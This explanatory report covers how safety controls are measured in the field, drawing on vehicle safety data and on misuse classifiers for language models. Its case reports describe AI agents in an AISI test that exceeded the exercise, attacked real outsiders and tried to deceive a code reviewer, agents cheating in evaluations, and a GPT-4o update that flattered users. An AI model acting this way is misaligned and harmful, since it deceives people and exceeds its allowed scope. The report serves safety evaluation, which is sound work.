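Even when testers attack an assembled system, they write the requests and simulate the traffic themselves. Data from a system in ordinary use record what real users do, how often they do it and, in some fields, who gets hurt. A developer who assumed 100 harmful requests per million may find 20, or may find that most harmful requests arrive in a format nobody tested.

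Field data show what happened with the control in place, but measuring its effect also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Researchers have four main ways to make this estimate from records.

### Four ways to compare

| Design | What it compares | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same system before and after the control arrives | Changed exposure: people use the system more, less or differently |
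| Matched comparison | Similar users or products with and without the control | Selection: those with the control differ in other ways |
| Staged rollout | Groups that receive the control at different times | Rare events: too few incidents to compare |
| Natural experiment | Periods or places that an outside event has separated | Under-reporting: the event also changes what people record |

Suppose a developer switches on a biological weapons classifier in May, and outside reports of misuse fall from 200 a month to 120. If the number of conversations also fell by 40 per cent because students went on holiday, the number of reports per conversation has not changed. Dividing reports by exposure (conversations, or miles for a car) solves this problem, provided the mix of users stays the same.

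The developer could use a matched comparison, comparing business customers who turned the classifier on with similar ones who did not over the same period. This avoids mistaking changes over time for effects of the classifier. But a bank that turns on an optional safeguard probably also checks who its users are, and the effects of the bank's other precautions would then be attributed to the classifier.

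In a staged rollout, the developer can remove the selection problem by choosing at random which accounts get the classifier first. But the developer still needs enough incidents to measure the effect, and for the worst harms nobody would wait for that many. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a control halves the rate of serious incidents, the developer needs about 45 incidents in the group without it and about half as many in an equally large group with it.

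In the staged deployment that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer releases a new model first to a few closely monitored partners, then to verified customers and researchers, and eventually to the public. The purpose is to collect data on usage and risks at each stage before moving to the next. However, the first users are the least likely to misuse the model, so finding few problems in the first stage is weak evidence that there will be few after public release.

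An accidental outage can serve as a natural experiment. If a misuse classifier crashes for six hours, the developer can compare those hours with the same hours a week earlier. Because the classifier also counts misuse, recorded misuse falls to zero during the outage. The comparison therefore works only if the developer counts harmful requests in both periods another way, such as by reviewing the logs later.

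### Emergency braking on the track and on the road

Road vehicles provide better field evidence than chatbots because a crash leaves damage, and often a police report, whether or not the car's safety system detected anything.

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. In a functional test, engineers drive the car towards a dummy vehicle on a test track at set speeds and record whether it stops in time. They know where the target is and can repeat the run until they understand a failure.

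The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) studies the same control in real crashes. Carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, share their data with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which analyses it. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) drew on data covering 98 million vehicles and 21.1 million crashes in 16 states, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. The analysis used 2.1 million of those crashes.

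MITRE found that cars with automatic emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front than cars without it. The reduction was 46 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for 2021 to 2023. For every 100 such crashes without the system, there would be 54 with the older systems and 48 with the newer ones, about a ninth fewer.

A car can pass every run on the track and still achieve only 49 per cent on the road. Suppose that the track conditions account for 40 per cent of real rear-end crashes, and that the system prevents all of those. In the other 60 per cent, which involve heavy rain, higher speeds or a vehicle cutting in, it prevents 15 per cent. The overall reduction is

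0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 15 = 49 per cent

(The split is invented.) An engineer could learn from the track result that the brakes and sensors work, but predicting the road result also requires knowing how often each condition occurs and how the system performs in conditions the track leaves out.

The reduction in crashes is much smaller for people outside cars, so a buyer who had heard only the 49 per cent figure would badly overestimate how much the car protects pedestrians. Vehicles with braking systems designed to detect pedestrians had 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists. MITRE describes this as the first statistically significant estimate that PARTS has obtained for these systems.

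Selection is the main worry with all these figures. People who buy a car with more safety equipment may drive more carefully, and newer cars differ from older ones in many ways besides their braking systems. MITRE attributes the rise from 46 to 52 per cent to better technology, which is likely, but changes in who buys the cars could account for some of the rise.

Road safety researchers can reduce the exposure problem by also counting crashes that the control should not affect. Suppose that cars without emergency braking hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind, while cars with it hit the car in front 510 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind. Both kinds of crash increase with mileage, so researchers can estimate a 49 per cent reduction without knowing how far the cars drove. Differences in how carefully people drive can still distort the result, and the method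 overstates the benefit if the system brakes for no reason and causes more cars to be hit from behind.

A false positive in this technology is called "phantom braking", when the car brakes for no reason. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026), adds that reports dropped sharply after software updates and that nobody reported a crash or injury. The updates may well have fixed the fault, but the fall in reports probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because drivers also get used to a nuisance or stop reporting it once they have complained. The absence of reported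 injuries is better evidence, since an injury is harder to ignore.

Crashes also differ in severity, so a control could prevent many minor crashes but few injuries. MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a PARTS follow-up, therefore studies crashes that caused injuries.

### Tesla's driver-engagement recall

Emergency braking acts by itself, but a control meant to keep a driver attentive works only if it changes what the driver does, so its effect is harder to measure.

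Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. In its original investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role. It concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were, in some circumstances, insufficient for a system of this kind. In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US models with Autopilot, 2,031,220 vehicles, and sent them a software update with five parts:

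- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, with which an accidental turn of the wheel cancels the whole system and the car slows noticeably;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway;
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts;
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system repeatedly has to cut off;
- larger, higher warnings on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.

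On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes of updated cars and the results of the agency's preliminary tests as reasons. It also notes that part of the remedy is optional and easy for a driver to reverse.

NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), sorts 20 crashes of updated cars into the three types from the original investigation. Nine cars hit something or someone in their path, six lost grip on a slippery road, and five crashed after the driver accidentally cancelled the automatic steering but not the speed control. At its test centre, NHTSA covered the driver-monitoring camera and found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. Drivers could also switch off the single-pull option while the car was moving.

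Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in a Fortune report (2024) that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems. The evidence at that point did not establish this. The test-centre result concerns cars with the camera covered, but the remedy may have been most likely to help drivers who leave it uncovered. The twenty crashes show only that the remedy did not prevent every crash. To determine whether it prevented any, NHTSA needed to know how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot.

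It therefore asked Tesla for mileage with Autopilot in use, monthly before the recall and weekly afterwards, with and without the update. These figures allow two comparisons, both flawed, one over time and one between cars that had the update and cars still waiting for it.

Even with exact mileage, a count as small as 20 crashes is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 12 to 31 over the same distance. Tesla also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes, and altered the sensitivity of the new driver monitoring after the recall. If crashes on slippery roads then fell, the recall might not have contributed. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left the separate updates out of the recall, and what reduction in crashes it had expected and achieved with each.

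The comparison group soon disappeared as well. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that Tesla had updated all but 37,703 of the cars by the end of 2024, and 2,007,492 of them, or 98.8 per cent, by the end of 2025. That figure is a generous measure of control coverage, because a car counts as remedied even if its owner never turns on the single-pull option.

Exposure has changed too, because Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States in January 2026 (Ro 2026, *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*). The inquiry also excludes Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance package. If Autopilot drivers switch to that package, Autopilot crashes will fall even if the remedy has made no one more attentive.

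The count of 20 crashes may also be too low because it came mainly from reports that carmakers must file under a federal order. CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems* describes a separate investigation into whether Tesla filed such reports late and whether more incidents remain unreported.

RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the regulator's database from April 2026, appears to list the inquiry into the remedy as open, two years after it began.

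### Waymo's record and one of its fixes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November.

The result of this matched comparison depends on how well the human benchmark reflects the same streets and conditions, and Waymo did the analysis itself. Still, selection would have to be extreme to explain a gap this large, and missing reports may make Waymo look worse by comparison, since people do not report every minor injury to the police. There is much less evidence about deaths. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would put its fatal crash rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all US roads.

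The 82 per cent figure is for the whole system: cameras and other sensors, driving software, speed limits that the car obeys, remote staff, and the absence of drunk or sleepy drivers. It doesn't show how much each part contributes. A particular control could be useless, or even harmful, and the total could still look excellent.

For example, US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars had driven past many of them. Waymo finished updating the software on every affected car on 17 November 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update was complete.

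The fix had full control coverage, and the fleet had a very good overall record, but neither fact established that the cars would stop for a school bus. Most of the incidents came after the update, so the fix was incomplete. The rate per bus could still have fallen, because a growing fleet passes more buses and people look harder for violations once a regulator is interested.

### What developers publish about language models

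When a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions, the exchange is logged, but usually nobody reads it unless a control flags it. Developers therefore tend to count what their controls caught. For example, Anthropic has published how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it reversed, and OpenAI has published descriptions of misuse that it detected and stopped.

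| Published figure | What it shows | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | How often the classifier raised an alarm | A lower threshold raises more alarms, many of them false |
| Account bans | How often the developer acted | One banned person may open ten new accounts |
| Reversed bans | Some of the developer's mistakes | Many people never appeal |
| Descriptions of detected misuse | That detection worked at least once | The developer chooses which cases to describe |

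Refusal rates on live traffic, such as the 0.05 per cent for Anthropic's production classifiers, are more informative because they have a denominator. However, they measure the burden on ordinary users and provide little information about misuse. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might track the performance of detection systems, trends in the sophistication of attacks, and how often interventions succeed. It gives no values for these, and detection performance and intervention success are hard to calculate without knowing what the controls missed.

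A total of detected misuse depends on three things:

Detected misuse = actual misuse × control coverage × recall

Suppose that a classifier detected 900 harmful requests in January and 540 in July. At least three different stories fit the fall.

| | Harmful requests | Control coverage | Recall | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 100% | 90% | 900 |
| July, less misuse | 600 | 100% | 90% | 540 |
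| July, worse detection | 1,000 | 100% | 54% | 540 |
| July, classifier missing from some products | 1,000 | 60% | 90% | 540 |

The classifier missed 60 requests in July in the first story and 460 in the other two. A developer who published only the last column could present any of the three as progress. A rising count is just as ambiguous, because it could reflect more misuse or a classifier that detects more of it.

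### Estimating the misses

Seeded test cases measure recall directly. The developer adds harmful requests it wrote itself to live traffic and counts how many the classifier catches. If the number of flagged requests falls in July but the classifier still catches 45 of 50 test cases, it probably still works and the fall needs another explanation. Catching only 27 would mean that detection has got worse.

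The seeds should enter through every product, because seeds sent only through the chat application cannot reveal that the API lacks the classifier. They should also reach the human reviewers, who may close a genuine alarm by mistake. But the developer writes the seeds, so they resemble misuse it already knows about, and the estimate is likely to be too high for new kinds of attack.

Human review of sampled requests can find misuse that nobody thought to plant as a test case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised Microsoft employees review flagged requests for some content in the Azure OpenAI Service. Reviewing flagged requests mainly helps to find false alarms. To find misuse that the classifier missed, people have to read requests that it let through.

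A simple random sample is an inefficient way to estimate how many harmful requests were missed. If reviewers read 10,000 of 10 million unflagged requests and find nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, there could still be up to 3,000 misses. Reviewers can do better by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 requests fall in that band, and reviewers read 500 and find four that are harmful. The estimate for the band is 4 / 500 × 10,000, or 80 misses, although with only four cases the true number could easily be from about 20 to 200.

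Most traffic scores below that band, and attacks that fool the classifier completely get very low scores, so reviewers need to sample some of this traffic too. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends keeping logs and analysing them later, which can reveal blind spots in real-time systems, but users may not want a company to keep their conversations or let its staff read them.

Outside reports provide a check that doesn't depend on the classifier's scores. Researchers, police or other companies may report misuse to the developer. Suppose they report 50 harmful requests from July, 27 of which the classifier had already flagged. If the reports are a fair sample of all misuse, the classifier's recall is 27 / 50, or 54 per cent. Since it detected 540 harmful requests, the total was about 540 / 0.54, or 1,000. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing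 them and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

The method assumes that outsiders and the classifier notice misuse independently. They probably don't, and GovAI raised this objection to OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with reports from employees. Outside reports then include too many cases that the classifier also caught, which makes the classifier's recall look too high and the total amount of misuse look too low. A developer can treat the estimate as an upper limit on recall if it has reason to think that most of the reported cases are obvious ones.

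The three methods fail in different ways, so they are most useful together. If estimated recall is 90 per cent from seeds but 54 per cent from outside reports, the developer should suspect that people have found an attack that its seeds don't include.

### How results expire

A control's measured performance applies to the users, model and attackers at the time of measurement. As these change, performance can drift, gradually or suddenly, even if the control stays the same.

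The effect of new users is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the classifier catches 96 per cent of harmful requests in English and 60 per cent in Arabic. When Arabic accounts for 5 per cent of harmful requests, overall recall is 94 per cent. If the product becomes popular in Egypt and the Arabic share rises to 30 per cent, overall recall falls to 85 per cent. A developer who tracked recall by language would see that neither figure had changed and that Arabic recall needed improvement.

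A new model can suddenly make a control obsolete. For example, the Frontier Model Forum points out that developers generally have to retrain probes for each new version. Retraining is often quick, but the old probe's test results do not apply to the new one. A new attack may be harder to notice than a new model, because a successful attacker has good reason to keep it secret and the number of detections may even fall.

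Repeated seeding can give early warning of a drop in recall. Suppose a developer sends 50 seeds a week, recall is normally 90 per cent, and an engineer investigates whenever the system catches 40 or fewer. Chance alone will trigger an investigation about one week in 40. If recall drops to 80 per cent, the probability of an investigation is 56 per cent in the first week and about 80 per cent within two.

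The seeds need replacing too. If the developer keeps training the classifier on the same 50 requests, it may catch all of them every week while attackers use different ones. New seeds based on recent outside reports and newly discovered attacks make the weekly figures harder to compare, but more relevant to current misuse.

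## Case reports of controls that failed

Weekly seeding can detect a drop in a classifier's recall, but explaining a particular failure requires reconstructing it step by step. Accident investigators have long done this for aircraft and cars, and AI developers have begun to publish their own accounts.

One well-documented failure proves that such a failure is possible, no matter how many tests the controls passed beforehand. A case report can also show the sequence of events, including which controls were off, which worked as designed and which nobody had checked. This is often more useful than a more precise estimate of recall, because a repair has to interrupt that sequence at some point.

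A single case can't show how often a failure happens, because an investigator who studies one crash does not study the thousands of trips that ended normally. Published cases are also unrepresentative, since somebody had to notice the failure and be willing or obliged to describe it. Even a complete account of the events leading to a failure doesn't show which one mattered most. That requires estimating what would have happened if one of them had been different.

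### A test car with its brakes' backup switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

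The car had three controls that might have prevented the collision: Uber's driving software, a human operator who was supposed to take over in an emergency, and Volvo's collision avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes. Volvo's system was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. The companies had considered them incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

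Uber's record before the crash looked good, but its mileage on the test route was too low to rule out a high death rate. For the 18 months before the crash, Uber's records listed 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across its test sites. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car did not hit a person in any of them. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that distance without a death is compatible with more than 500 deaths per 100 million miles, which is several hundred times the average for US roads.

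Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to prevent violent stops after false alarms. By then the car could not avoid her within Uber's braking limits, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

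The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. It also criticised Uber for relying so heavily on operators' attention. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the few checks it made in the year before the crash.

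To estimate what its disabled system would have done, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash. These results may be too favorable, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Also, when the simulated brakes came on, the real car was still going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function was supposed to work. Still, the simulation suggests that the woman may well have survived if the system had been left on.

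Volvo's system could have passed every functional test and still made no difference that night, because it was switched off. The unanswered integration question was how much protection the assembled car offered with Uber's software on and Volvo's off. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber resolved the incompatibility by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.

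### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI's pre-release review failed to stop a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

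OpenAI reviewed the model by running it on fixed sets of test questions, checking it for dangerous behaviour, having experienced staff talk to it, and giving it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups of people. The fixed tests generally looked good and the A/B test users seemed to like the new version, but some of the experienced staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

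The A/B test deserves the most attention because it measured something relevant and still produced the wrong result. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model will score well on a test of how much users like it. Running the test on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in that result. The thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had added to training as a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) had the same weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

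OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, which left a gap in coverage. The update also raised a question about integration, because it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not report any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

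OpenAI also did not publish the share of conversations that became sycophantic or the number of people the update harmed. The case shows that a model can pass this kind of review and still need to be withdrawn within days. It cannot be used to estimate how many other updates have had similar problems too mild for anyone to notice.

### Agents that left the exercise

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a failure in its own testing. While it was measuring how well AI agents could attack a simulated computer network, some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet (*Incident Report*, 2026).

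The institute had deliberately relaxed some controls. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. This is a normal way to find out what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, disabled its biology filters for SecureBio. The remaining controls were a sandbox that separated the agents from the institute's other systems, the models' training to behave well, and general security monitoring.

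The institute had judged the risk of open access acceptable based on its experience with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

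No agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems, but the sandbox's open internet connection left outsiders unprotected. A functional test of its containment would have passed and missed this danger. The unanswered question was whether the sandbox was effective against a threat model that included harm to outsiders.

Unlike most case reports, this one gives the total number of runs, so rates can be calculated for each model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent), and the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task instructions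 also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents believed they were still in a fictional exercise.

The institute announced three changes. It is building finer controls on network access into its cyber tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is adding live monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It is also redesigning its evaluations to assume that a capable agent may try to exceed its task, and adding checks that the intended solution works. On 1 October, a post on AISI's *Blog* described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

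Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes independently checking that the controls in test environments like this one work, rather than relying on the announcement that they are in place. To check a network rule meant to block internet access, for example, someone attempts a connection and looks at a separately collected traffic record to see whether the rule stopped it. The check has to be repeated whenever a change to the environment could affect the rule. Lu also recommends an outer boundary that stays in force when evaluators deliberately relax the controls inside it. The institute's set-up had no such boundary.

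### A repair that did not hold

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times in the spring of 2026, six times in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs marking the ramps as closed. In the Bay Area, the software either prioritised avoiding another hazard or misread the construction zone.

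Waymo stopped freeway service in May and in June recalled 3,871 of its driving systems, which could enter and drive in freeway construction zones. From 16 June it updated the software to detect and avoid these zones, according to an unofficial listing of the recall records (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the company then resumed freeway service, beginning in Phoenix. By the autumn, the hazard was known, there was a specific repair for it, and Waymo had a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers.

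That autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In November, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the Highway 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. Before the ban, it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, 2026).

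As with Waymo's school-bus fix, the new incident proves that the repair was incomplete, but the repair may still have helped. The three cars probably ran similar software and met the same closure, so the incident should not count as three separate failures.

The public accounts don't show whether Waymo had tested its cars on closures like the one on Highway 101. If it hadn't, its test coverage was too low. If it had and the cars had passed, the tests were poor predictors of performance on the road, and Waymo's evidence of effectiveness was inadequate.

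To get its cars back on California's freeways, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things. This will be harder without freeway driving to learn from. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, so much of the new evidence will presumably have to come from simulation, closed tracks or cars with a driver on board. The ban is an effective control in the meantime, since a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone, but months without an incident under the ban won't show whether the software is safe.

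### The trouble with hindsight

Any failure can be called a coverage gap afterwards if it is described in enough detail, because no earlier test will have matched every detail. For example, nobody at Uber had tested how its self-driving car would respond to a woman in a dark coat pushing a red bicycle across that stretch of road at 9:58 p.m. while the operator watched television. Calling a failure a coverage gap in this sense therefore doesn't show whether the testers did a bad job.

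Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. Some of OpenAI's testers correctly felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. But OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless updates had also felt slightly off, so it is unclear how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time.

Under a stricter test, "coverage gap" is a fair criticism only if the scenario was both foreseeable and within the stated scope. A scenario was foreseeable if documents or experience from before the failure already described it in about as much detail as a list of tests would. It was within scope if it fell within the conditions in which the developer had said the system would operate or the control would work. Testers should have tried any scenario that meets both conditions.

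If a scenario was foreseeable but outside the control's scope, the developer has to extend the control, add another one, or keep the system out of that situation. More tests of the same control won't help. If the scenario was in scope but nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, the testers should add it to the list of scenarios to test. If it was neither foreseeable nor in scope, it is weak evidence about the quality of the earlier tests.

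Uber's case meets both conditions. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. Uber also allowed testing on urban roads, at night, at up to 45 mph. If, as Uber could argue, handling jaywalkers was the operator's job and never the software's, then the operator was the control that needed testing, and the 18 phone violations had already shown how that control could fail.

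OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the spec has "an entire section" on the subject. Waymo's case is the easiest of the four to assess, because the company had filed a recall for the same hazard five months earlier.

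AISI's case is different. On 21 July, days before the incident, it had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so it knew that agents looked for routes it had not intended. However, cheating in a test is quite different from deceiving a stranger, and AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. It had built the sandbox to protect its own systems, so more attempts to break the sandbox would have found nothing wrong. Calling this a coverage gap would therefore lead AISI towards the wrong fix.

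| Case | Evidence beforehand | Main question left open | Foreseeable? | In stated scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | About 50,000 trips on the route | Integration | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Good offline tests; users liked the update | Test coverage and integration | Yes | Yes |
| AISI, 2026 | Experience with earlier models | Effectiveness | Partly | No |
| Waymo, 2026 | A software repair after 13 incidents | Test coverage or effectiveness | Yes | Yes |

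Under the stricter test, a developer can avoid any coverage gap by stating a very narrow scope. Waymo could declare construction zones out of scope, but it would then have to show that its cars stay out of them, which was the original problem. A scope limit should therefore count only if something enforces it. For example, Uber's software could start only on routes that Uber had mapped, but Uber relied on the operators to observe the weather limits.

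### From a failure to a test

Uber replayed the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018, six months after it happened. The simulated car recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began to brake more than four seconds before it, and did not hit her.

A replay is a useful regression test (a check that an old fault has not come back), but it covers only one case, and the engineers already knew that case when they wrote the repair. Running the old software through the same replay first is sensible, because if it also passes, the replay has left out whatever caused the failure.

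The next step is to create variations of the case. Volvo's 20 variations changed the woman's walking speed and angle. A fuller set might also vary the lighting, the speed of the car and what the person is carrying. Engineers should see only some of the variations while working on the repair, with the rest kept for the final test, just as a classifier's test set should not contain its training examples.

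Replays alone would be weak evidence for Waymo. Even if the updated software passed simulations of all 13 spring incidents, and even if those incidents were a fair sample of closures, which they are not, it could still fail at about a fifth of closures. Waymo would need to test many more layouts, including ones its cars had handled correctly, to check that the repair had not broken anything.

New tests also need to include harmless cases. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay before emergency braking, which it had introduced because of false alarms. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show whether they would increase at 45 mph.

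Within two months, the UK institute turned its incident into a test for other models. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The agents in July had attempted this kind of attack on a real project. The institute can repeat a simulation many times without involving strangers and count how often each model misbehaves, whereas a case report usually lacks the number of runs needed to calculate a rate. The rates apply only to the simulated conditions.

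It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. More developers should do this, because a newly discovered failure may have already happened several times, and checking old records can show whether it did with much less work than running new tests.

Testers should report results on these additions separately from those on the old set. A set that contains every known failure is deliberately harder than ordinary use, so a control's recall on it may fall from 96 to 90 per cent even though the control has not changed.

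A new test also has to be able to stop a release. Under the old decision rule, good A/B results might have outweighed a failed sycophancy test, as they had outweighed other warnings. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and despite good A/B results.

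## Reviews of what developers and auditors check

OpenAI has promised in writing to add sycophancy tests to its release process, but outsiders can check this only if OpenAI publishes the tests or lets somebody watch them. Much of the evidence about how developers test their controls comes from reading such commitments, test reports and program code rather than from running the controls.

Reading published material is quick enough for a review to cover a hundred projects, which a red team could not do. A review can show what developers have promised and which tests hardly anyone mentions. However, a developer may run tests that it never publishes, or describe procedures that its staff don't follow. Suppose that 60 of 100 projects test their agents against hostile instructions, but only five keep those tests in their public code. A survey of the code would find such tests in 5 per cent of projects.

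### Tests in 157 agent projects

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, September 2026) covers 157 open-source AI agent projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each project had at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". The researchers looked for tests and controls in the code, settings and documentation, but did not check whether they worked.

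| Tests found in the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or exercises resembling red teaming | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak, adversarial or red-team tests | 8 | 5.1% |

The categories overlap. The 49.7 per cent category includes benchmarks of whether an agent completes its task, so the figure doesn't mean that half of the projects attack their own agents.

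Many of the security tests are functional tests of a control. For example, the developers of browser-use, an agent that operates a web browser, test that it can't open forbidden sites and that it removes password fields from its record of a page. Such tests can pass even if a web page can cause the agent to misuse a site it is allowed to open. Detecting that requires an adversarial test, which only eight projects had. Dai and colleagues found no such tests in 97.8 per cent of the projects they thought needed them.

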